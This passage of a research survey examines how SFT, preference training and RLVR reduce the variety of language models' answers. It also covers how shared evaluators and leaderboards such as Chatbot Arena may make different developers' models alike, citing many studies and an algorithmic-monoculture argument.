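SFT on samples from p reduces this KL divergence. If the divergence falls to 0.01, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are.

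In practice, this took surprisingly little data. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistant models on answers to three large opinion surveys, with each prompt describing a demographic group. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level, as happened with the one model that began near it, whose ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

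One study compared how much the structure of programs varied between four models' solutions and accepted human solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, two models were more varied than the human solutions and two were less varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 means equal variety. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

The surveys are a favourable case, because many people answer the same question and the model has only a few options to choose from. Ordinary SFT data often contain only one answer to each request, and a task such as writing an essay has no short list of options. A ratio of 1 also doesn't show that a model's answers are right, since they could be wrong but have the right amount of variety. But the result counts against the claims that imitation unavoidably causes narrowing and that later training can't reverse it.

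### Evaluators' influence through the examples

Olmo 3's SFT stage comes before any reward in its own training, but it uses examples from models that had already been trained with rewards. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which generated the examples for the Think line, had gone through reinforcement learning, and the GPT models behind part of the Instruct data had gone through preference training. If SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, Olmo 3 may have copied narrowing that an evaluator had already caused in these models.

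Evaluators can also shape a model through the choice of training examples. The raters who scored the samples for text-davinci-002 shaped that model without RLHF. Even the experiments of Fortier and colleagues involved evaluators, since they used Claude to write the added metaphors and a reward model to select which saved copy of each fine-tuned model to use. Neither easily explains why the model preferred rivers, because the first set of 30 metaphors avoided them.

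The base-model results are harder to attribute to evaluators, but some of the same doubt remains because web text now includes many answers written by assistants, and some developers deliberately add such answers to pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other two models to converge. An opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." might then lead a base model to imitate assistants that had already narrowed.

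The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is almost no evidence that rewards do little harm to variety in creative writing. None of these models received a reward for stories, and their training kept the variety of the base model's stories because it left the stories much as they were. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, whereas it preferred those of the finished Think and Instruct models more than 97% of the time.

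Even in mathematics, the RL-Zero model with a mathematics reward was right on only 61% of single attempts at school problems, five points more than the base model. More informative are the two cases in which direct reinforcement learning clearly improved a skill:

- With a reward for following instructions, the share of IFEval requests that the model satisfied rose from 45% to 60%. Its answers became about 14% more varied, and the correct ones became more varied too.
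- With a programming reward and longer training, accuracy on HumanEval rose to 67%, from at most 18%. The correct programs were about a quarter less varied than the base model's on an embedding measure designed for code, but almost as varied in structure.

These cases suggest that a reward that accepts many good answers can improve a model without narrowing it much. They involve automatic checks, though, so they aren't evidence about reward models that favour familiar text. Automatic checks can also reduce variety. In the Instruct line, RLVR removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's level on school mathematics, after DPO had increased it.

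Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of preference rewards, because people wrote the summaries used for SFT and the large drop in variety came with RLHF. But they did not report the base model's variety, so their experiment cannot show how much SFT had already removed.

To separate the causes, researchers would start with one base model, ideally trained only on text from before assistants became common. They would fine-tune copies of it on the same requests, using a different source of answers for each copy: many people, the base model itself, one reward-trained assistant, or several such assistants. They would match the answers for length and quality. They would then duplicate each fine-tuned copy, leaving one version as it is and giving the other preference training that rewards good stories and essays. They would also give this preference training to a copy of the base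 model that had no supervised fine-tuning.

If, before any preference training, the copies trained on human answers were already much narrower than the people who wrote those answers, the cause would lie in pretraining or in SFT itself. If only the copies trained on assistants' answers narrowed, the evaluators of those assistants would be the likelier source. If the models stayed varied until preference training began, the new reward would be the cause. The people's answers would also provide the human baseline that most of these studies lack.

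## The view that narrowing mostly removes poor answers

Most measurements of lost variety start from a base model, and much of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, broken formatting and off-topic text. Few users would prefer the base model that rambled on after naming George W. Bush to the assistant that answered and stopped. On HumanEval, almost all the variety that Olmo 3 lost was among incorrect programs.

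Most people also ask a question once and read one answer. Suppose a model converts a medicine dose correctly 60% of the time and gives one of ten different wrong answers the rest of the time. After training, it is right 99% of the time. Its answers are far more uniform, and its users are better off. When a question has one right answer, a reliable model has to give the same answer each time. On this view, lost variety is mostly a by-product of the reliability people wanted.

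### Counting only the good answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by counting variety only among acceptable answers. In its simplest form, the measure is the number of different acceptable answers divided by the number of attempts. Suppose one model writes ten programs, four of which work and do different things. A second writes ten working programs that do only five different things. The first scores 0.4 and the second 0.5, although half of the second model's programs are repeats.

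In one experiment, researchers gave models from the Llama family 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left the program's purpose open, and collected 32 programs per task from each model. A program counted as working if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. On a measure that rewarded programs for both working and differing from one another, models with preference training or reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models, which scored higher than base models. The preference-trained models produced more duplicates among their working programs than the SFT models did, but scored higher because more of their programs worked.

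For stories, an AI judge scored the quality of each one and the difference between pairs. A pair's score is the first story's quality times the second's, times the difference between them. The table gives averages over three prompt formats for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | Quality | Difference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
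| After SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| After DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| After RLVR | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled the combined score, which supports the view that a base model's variety is mostly worthless. DPO then raised quality by half but cut the difference between stories by almost half, so the two effects cancelled out. Shypula and colleagues report a large advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT in their summary tests of creative writing, but neither these raw scores nor those for the 70-billion-parameter version show one.

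The tie depends on the formula, which in effect squares quality. If the formula multiplied by quality only once, the SFT version would score about 34 and the final version about 25.

A fixed quality threshold can also change the result. Suppose one model gives ten different ideas with quality scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Another gives ten answers that all score 0.85 but cover only four ideas. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model leads by six acceptable ideas to four. At 0.8, the second leads by four to three. At 0.9, the first leads by two to none, because only it produces answers that good. In a small brainstorming test, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-trained models had a slight lead over SFT models with the weighted score and no lead with a threshold of 0.5. Neither result was statistically significant.

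GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories, and it may share the biases of the evaluators used in training. If so, part of the rise in quality scores comes from the typicality bias or the bias toward length described earlier.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Mathematics and programming offer a cleaner test, because an automatic check has no taste in style. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they started from generally caught up and overtook them. The table follows Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

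| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came early, with little loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by 3.2 points but lowered the score at 256 attempts by 4.4 points. The loss of coverage also varied with the algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts.

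Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones. As evidence, they show the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. They contrast RLVR with distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's solutions. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

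### Why coverage can fall while accuracy rises

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average single-attempt accuracy is 26%, and it will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts. After training, it solves the first problem in 95% of attempts and the second in 0.01%. Single-attempt accuracy has risen to 47.5%, but the model now has only a 2.5% chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts. Its average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts has therefore fallen from almost 100% to about 51%.

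Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training can make a model lose the ability to solve the second kind of problem. If 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model favour its usual approaches. The rare correct approach may disappear before training has rewarded it often enough. Zhou notes that the ideal solution with a KL penalty would make correct answers more likely on every such problem, so this loss comes from learning from small samples rather than from the objective.

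Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the narrowing more to training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of eight will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts if that rate is accurate. More training on the problem can't expand coverage, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

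### What counts as solving a problem

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each, the number Yue and colleagues used for the 2024 exam. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of attempts are correct. With τ at 90%, the base model in the example above covers neither problem and the trained model covers one.

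*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. It finds that right answers reached through flawed reasoning had inflated the base model's score when the model was given many attempts at each problem. On one benchmark, Minerva, the trained model still showed no improvement.

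Guessing can't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared trained models with their starting models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with unusually long reinforcement learning gained 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, lost 175 and kept 2,388. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 8, lost 23 and kept 2,418. Much of the benefit was greater reliability on questions the starting model could already solve with enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, the smaller model's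 single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, although both versions reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28% but cut the share of questions solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

RLVR can also add abilities. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images never solved the harder mazes in 512 attempts before training, but sometimes solved them afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that during training a model began to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. The claim that RLVR teaches nothing new is too strong, but the finding that it usually reduces coverage still stands.

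### Changing the objective to protect coverage

If p is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is the rate at which pass@k rises with p. With k = 16, the slope is about 13.8 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one that it solves half the time. Ordinary training gives equal weight to a small increase in p on either problem, while training directly on pass@k puts nearly all the weight on the harder one.

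Chen and colleagues use this slope, averaged over the uncertainty about p, to decide how much each problem should count, and skip problems that the model already solves often. They call the method Bayesian boundary gating. The table compares it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Test | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
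| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The method restores coverage but lowers the score on a single attempt by one or two points. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point lead over the base model amounts to three problems. The method also gives correct answers a smaller reward, and that change alone brought AIME coverage back to the base model's level.

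Zhou's remedy and boundary gating treat the hardest problems in opposite ways. Zhou's remedy trains normally on problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and on the rest it only keeps the model close to the base model. Boundary gating gives most weight to problems with no successes and penalises the wrong attempts. Both methods improved coverage over GRPO, so the experiments do not show which explanation of the lost coverage is right.

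Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty instead. They collect the model's own correct answers to problems it solves in at least six of eight attempts. On those problems, training only keeps the model close to the stored answers, using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical alternative. The other problems have no penalty. On a test of writing database queries, Llama 3.1 8B performed as follows:

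| Training | Most probable answer correct | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% |

Li, Zhou and colleagues blame reverse KL for much of the collapse, but on the first test it did as well as forward KL. The direction mattered more on a second set of queries that the model hadn't trained on, where coverage fell from 93.2% before training to 85.7% with forward KL and 80.6% with reverse KL. Rehearsing old answers seems to protect skills that the new training neglects. Applying both the Jensen–Shannon penalty and the reward to every problem raised coverage on the first test to 76.6%, above the untrained model's, but accuracy on the most probable answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

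### Open problems solved in 2026

The experiments that gave models many attempts used fairly small open models. Far more capable systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026. These systems may have lost some variety in training, but they kept enough to find proofs that mathematicians had not.

The results do not show that the training preserved variety. Solving an open problem takes only one successful attempt, and a count of solved problems leaves out the failed attempts and the problems that a more varied system might also have solved. Without a comparison with the base models, it is also unclear whether the successes came mostly from better pretraining, larger searches or RLVR itself. To measure narrowing, researchers would give one system the same problem many times and count the different proofs.

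The successes also weaken the argument from reliability. A proof checker can discard any number of failed proofs, so a system that proves a theorem only once in 10,000 attempts is still very useful.

### Tasks that need more than one good answer

A writer who asks for ten story premises and keeps the best one cares little about the average. If one model's premises all score 7 out of 10 and another's range from 3 to 9 with an average of 6, the second model is more useful to the writer. Originality also depends on what other people have written. The hundredth story about the same lighthouse keeper may be as polished as the first, and a judge that reads each story alone will approve them all.

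On contested questions, this view depends on someone's judgement of which answers are poor. If an AI judge gives lower scores to answers on one side of the debate about assisted dying, a measure of quality-adjusted diversity based on its scores will count the loss of those answers as an improvement.

A model that stands in for survey respondents must sometimes give wrong answers. If 30% of the public hold a false belief, the model should express it 30% of the time. Training that removes the mistake makes the model simulate the public less accurately, even though it improves the model's advice.

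Searching through many sampled answers depends on rare successes, which training can remove. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning using the same base model and mathematics problems. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, and the SFT model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67% and the reinforcement-learning model 55%. The reinforcement-learning model is therefore the better choice for someone who will read a single answer, and the SFT model for someone who can check hundreds automatically.

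## Whether shared evaluators make different developers' models alike

A user who tires of one model's answers can ask another developer's model, but this helps only if the second model answers differently. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it does. They used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and it classed 26,070 as open-ended, meaning they had many acceptable answers. More than half of these asked for creative content, and about 15% asked for ideas.

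Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of these requests and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity to each other above 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

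Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim phone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, but both come from one developer, so the match is weak evidence of convergence between companies.

Schaeffer and colleagues found similarity scores of about 0.7 even for answers with different ideas, so the least similar pairs of models in the study may share few ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas score above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, so some narrowing remains after correcting for this. Nobody has published the same correction for pairs from different models.

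Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request from the pool of 1,250 and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 could come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the 50 answers would come from about 22 models. The observed figure of eight is between the two, and closer to the figure for distinct models.

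Counting how often models use the same idea gives clearer evidence of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original study's metaphors for time, written by 43 models, and found a river in 90% of them, so most of the models must have relied on the same image. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics the researchers tried on newer models, so other requests probably produce less agreement.

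### Comparisons with people

The original study had no human answers for comparison, but several studies from 2026 did. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts and human-written stories for them from a Reddit forum, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Readers chose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story. When one model wrote the reference and the choices were by another model and a person, readers picked the model's story 91% of the time.

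When a person had written the reference, readers also tended to pick the model's story, doing so 73% of the time, though there were only 11 such comparisons. This could happen if models write close to the middle of the human range, because a typical story can be fairly close to two people's stories that are far from each other. An automatic method, which agreed with the readers on 82% of comparisons, found the same clustering among all ten models. When a model had written the reference, a person's story was chosen in only 9% to 17% of the comparisons that offered one.

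*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* with essays on the same questions by models from five developers. Of the human essays, 65.3% made a main argument that no other contributor to the debate made, compared with 3.4% of the models' essays. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about advertising, the importance of washing hands and religious purification.

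The gap probably overstates the difference between models and ordinary people. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors have a reason to choose people who disagree. Kim and colleagues also used one representative argument per model, which leaves out variety across a model's attempts. The 3.4% therefore shows only that the models' typical arguments coincide. When asked for a varied set of essays, the models made unique arguments 45% to 82% of the time, but a typical model still covered only about half of the arguments people had made.

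*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extends the human comparison to 13 languages. In every language, two answers from the same model were more alike on average than answers from two different people, even on a measure that compares short strings of letters instead of embeddings. This is evidence of narrowing, but one person answering the same question repeatedly might also give similar answers.

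### Alike in meaning, different in form

How much models converge depends heavily on what researchers measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests using 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers, most of which responded to different requests. They then combined the three distances into a score:

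N = (random − different models) / (random − same model)

N is 1 if two models' answers differ from each other no more than repeated answers from one model do, and 0 if they differ as much as random answers do.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random answers | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
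| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The scores vary widely, which is a reason for caution about any single measure, but N exaggerates the contrast between meaning and wording. A request largely determines what an answer is about but hardly affects how it opens. Random answers therefore differ greatly in meaning, which raises N for meaning, while their openings differ not much more than usual, which keeps N for openings low. People's answers would probably show some of the same pattern.

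N depends on the reference point, which here is 0.895. If answers with different ideas, written for the same request, had an average embedding distance of 0.25, using that figure instead would reduce N from 0.905 to about 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Whole-answer embeddings correlated with the ratings for meaning at only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-by-sentence measure, so they are an imperfect measure of shared content. Their correlation with the ratings for form was 0.14, which was not statistically significant, so they reveal almost nothing about whether answers are presented alike.

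Cross-model distance has a further problem, which is that it mixes convergence with narrowing. If researchers scale every embedding vector to length one, the average cosine distance between the answers of models A and B splits exactly into two parts:

D(A, B) = [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] / 2 + ½‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

D(A, A) is the average distance between two independent answers from A, and μ_A is the average of A's vectors. The first part measures how much each model's own answers vary, and the second measures how far apart the models' average answers are. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the distance of 0.176 consists of 0.101 from variety within models and 0.075 from differences between them. Two models that both became narrower would therefore seem to become more alike even if their average answers stayed as far apart as before.

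Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to compare three years of models and found that their outputs had become less diverse. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026 in five families of open models. But each model's own answers also became more alike on most of the team's measures, so part of this fall may come from narrowing within each model. The sentence-by-sentence distance between models, however, rose by 10%, and the distance between their closing phrases rose by 169%. The models' answers became more similar in their use of lists but less similar in length and vocabulary.

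### How one evaluator could pull models together

The closed-form solution from earlier shows how sharing an evaluator could make developers' models more alike. Suppose one developer's reference model compares time to a river 70% of the time and to a thief 30% of the time, and another's does the reverse. Both developers train against the same reward model, which scores the river 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.1, their trained models choose the river 86% and 54% of the time. With β = 0.01, both choose it more than 99.9% of the time, and the original difference has almost disappeared.

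If the second developer instead used an evaluator that scored the thief 0.1 points higher, both models would become equally narrow but would settle on different metaphors. Equal rewards leave each model's original proportions unchanged, so sharing an evaluator makes models converge only where the evaluator prefers one answer. Separate evaluators with the same preferences would have the same effect, so we can't conclude from convergence alone that developers share an evaluator.

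Developers can share an evaluator without coordinating. They may download the same reward model or use the same few AI judges to label their preference data. As described earlier, a GPT model judged some of the pairs used to train Olmo 3. If other developers use the same judge, their models will also be trained towards its preferences.

Kim and colleagues' tests suggest that popular evaluators share some preferences. They gave six evaluators, including two general-purpose reward models and several AI judges, essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the debate and essays whose argument was unique. Each evaluator favoured the common argument in 59% to 75% of debates. The common arguments may have been better, since several people can reach the same conclusion for good reasons. Still, the preference was usually stronger in the evaluators built to predict human preferences than in those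 built to judge argument or creative writing.

The two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, also preferred a model's essay to a person's in every debate when both essays made the same main argument. A reward model built for creative writing had no clear preference, so an evaluator need not favour the way language models write. These results don't show why the general-purpose ones do. Those two reward models may have shaped current language models, or they may have similar preferences to the evaluators that did.

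Jiang and colleagues looked at how evaluators treat answers that people like equally. They collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each of 750 answers and 25 people comparing the answers in each of 500 pairs. They compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores followed the average human judgement less closely when the answers were of similar quality, and when the raters disagreed.

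Part of this drop is statistical. When answers have nearly equal average ratings, chance differences between raters account for more of the remaining variation, so even an excellent evaluator would show a lower correlation. The finding still matters for training, because if an evaluator scores one of two equally popular answers slightly higher, that answer can become dominant in every model trained against that evaluator.

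Qiu and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly, by comparing Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. The embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so it fell by about a third during DPO, the preference training stage. But the Allen Institute for AI made both models, and the study had no comparison pair trained with unrelated evaluators. Fortier and colleagues found that DPO also made the answers within each model family more alike, so some of the fall is probably due to that narrowing.

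### Leaderboards that developers tune for

A public leaderboard can act as a shared evaluator even if developers use different reward models. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes and ranks the models by score. A developer can test several versions of a model there and release the one voters like best.

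Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that the site let some developers test versions privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

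Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing among versions by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The uncertainty ranges overlap within each pair. A simulation suggested bigger gains, although the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

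Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They measured how often it beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of requests taken from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

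Training on the site's data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. Developers who want a high rank therefore have good reason to use such data, and those with more of it have an advantage.

Many of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the study's claims. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that open models make up 40.9% of the leaderboard's statistics, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which total 38.6%. LMArena also says that the numbers behind the claimed 100-point gain have nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, which is a fair objection because the gain was simulated.

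The operators said they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this misses the main problem, since a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the highest-scoring one. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the operators denied that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage. But the highest of several noisy scores is higher, on average, than a single score. Collecting fresh votes after release would remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the developer would still have chosen the version that suited the site's voters.

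If many developers do this, the same voters help select all their models. Neither side of the dispute measured whether this makes the models' answers more alike, so the leaderboard is a plausible cause without direct evidence. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest any effect is uneven. Voters' tastes could explain why models became more similar in their use of lists, but some other influence must explain why their openings and closings became less similar.

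### Shared text and copied answers

Developers also train their models on much of the same text. Base models from different developers can already favour the same few metaphors when a prompt resembles an assistant's reply, so some convergence can occur without a shared evaluator. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on other models' outputs as possible causes of convergence, but did not test either.

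*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute contained at least one of 11 words, including names, places and professions. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so it was possible to check whether the frequency of these words there explained the convergence. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words, and their frequency in pretraining data did not explain the pattern either.

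This counts against the simplest version of the shared-text explanation, in which models repeat whatever is common, but other versions remain possible. A request for a short story may resemble a small part of the training text in which lighthouses are frequent, or training may amplify a slight preference. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* speculates that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave them with a smaller stock of safe material. If so, different developers' models could become alike because their evaluators penalise the same things, even if those evaluators have no preferences in common.

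The effects of copying are harder to separate from those of evaluation. If models fine-tuned on another assistant's answers inherit habits it learned from its evaluator, as Olmo 3 may have done, a popular assistant can spread one evaluator's preferences across the industry. But copying can also spread habits the assistant learned from its pretraining text, and the resulting similarity would look the same.

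### Why sharing the best evaluator can make everyone worse off

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a single flaw will affect all of them at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong and the shared algorithm is more accurate than any alternative.

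A simplified example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate, worth 100 to either firm, and many ordinary candidates worth 0. Each firm has its own reviewer, who recognises the outstanding candidate half the time, independently of the other firm's reviewer. Both firms could instead use a shared evaluator, which recognises the candidate 70% of the time. The firms hire in a random order, so if both want the same person, each has an equal chance of getting them. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire:

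| | Rival uses the shared evaluator | Rival uses its own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the shared evaluator | 35 | 52.5 |
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 32.5 | 37.5 |

A firm gains by using the shared evaluator whatever its rival does, so both firms use it and get 35 each. They would get 37.5 each if both kept their own reviewers, because two independent reviewers both overlook the outstanding candidate only 25% of the time, while the shared evaluator overlooks the candidate 30% of the time.

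The result depends on the shared evaluator being only moderately better. If it recognised the candidate more than 75% of the time, both firms would benefit from sharing it. If it did so less than two-thirds of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better with its own reviewer.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general version for two firms that rank candidates with some random error, under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the person either ranking puts first must be better, on average, than the person it puts second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own reviewers are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will choose, even though they would be better off overall if both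 used their own reviewers.

The losses can be small. In one of their examples, three firms choosing from four candidates get about 0.551 each with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with independent reviewers. In another, the total loss is about 4%. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to whole rankings, sharing has no effect of its own. Under some other assumptions, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring market.

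The hiring model applies only partly to language models. Two firms can't hire the same person, but two assistants can give the same correct dose of a medicine and both answers are still useful. The comparison works better for business ideas, story premises or approaches to an unsolved problem, where a second copy adds little. If developers all adopt the most accurate evaluator available, each may improve its own model, but people who consult several models lose the chance that one will find what the others missed.

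### Measuring the evaluator's share

An experiment could separate the evaluator from the other causes by crossing them. Researchers would take four base models trained on text that overlaps as little as possible, fine-tune each on the same answers written by people, and train a copy of each against each of four evaluators. This would produce 16 models and 120 pairs:

| What the two models share | Number of pairs |
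|---|---|
| The evaluator but not the base model | 24 |
| The base model but not the evaluator | 24 |
| Neither | 72 |

Researchers would count ideas and measure the distance between the models' average answers before and after the final stage, so that they did not mistake narrowing within each model for convergence between models. If models with a common evaluator moved closer together than models that shared neither, the difference would measure the effect of sharing it. If all 120 pairs moved closer by the same amount, the cause would be something common to all the training, such as a preference shared by all four evaluators. A real test would therefore use evaluators based on separate groups of raters, with no AI-written labels, because researchers would learn very little from four reward models fitted to the same comparisons.

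Researchers could use existing models for an easier test of whether leaderboards make different developers' models alike. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models that differ only in how much Chatbot Arena data they received, so researchers could measure whether more of this data brings the models' answers closer to those of other companies' models. Developers could also compare the versions they tested privately. If the released versions are consistently more similar to rivals' models than the rejected versions are, choosing by leaderboard score is making models converge.

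## Whether several evaluators give independent judgements

If training against one evaluator makes a model adopt that evaluator's preferences, developers could instead average the scores of several evaluators. Errors in opposite directions would cancel, but errors that the evaluators share would remain. Even if the evaluators make different errors, a more accurate score may not make the model's answers more varied.

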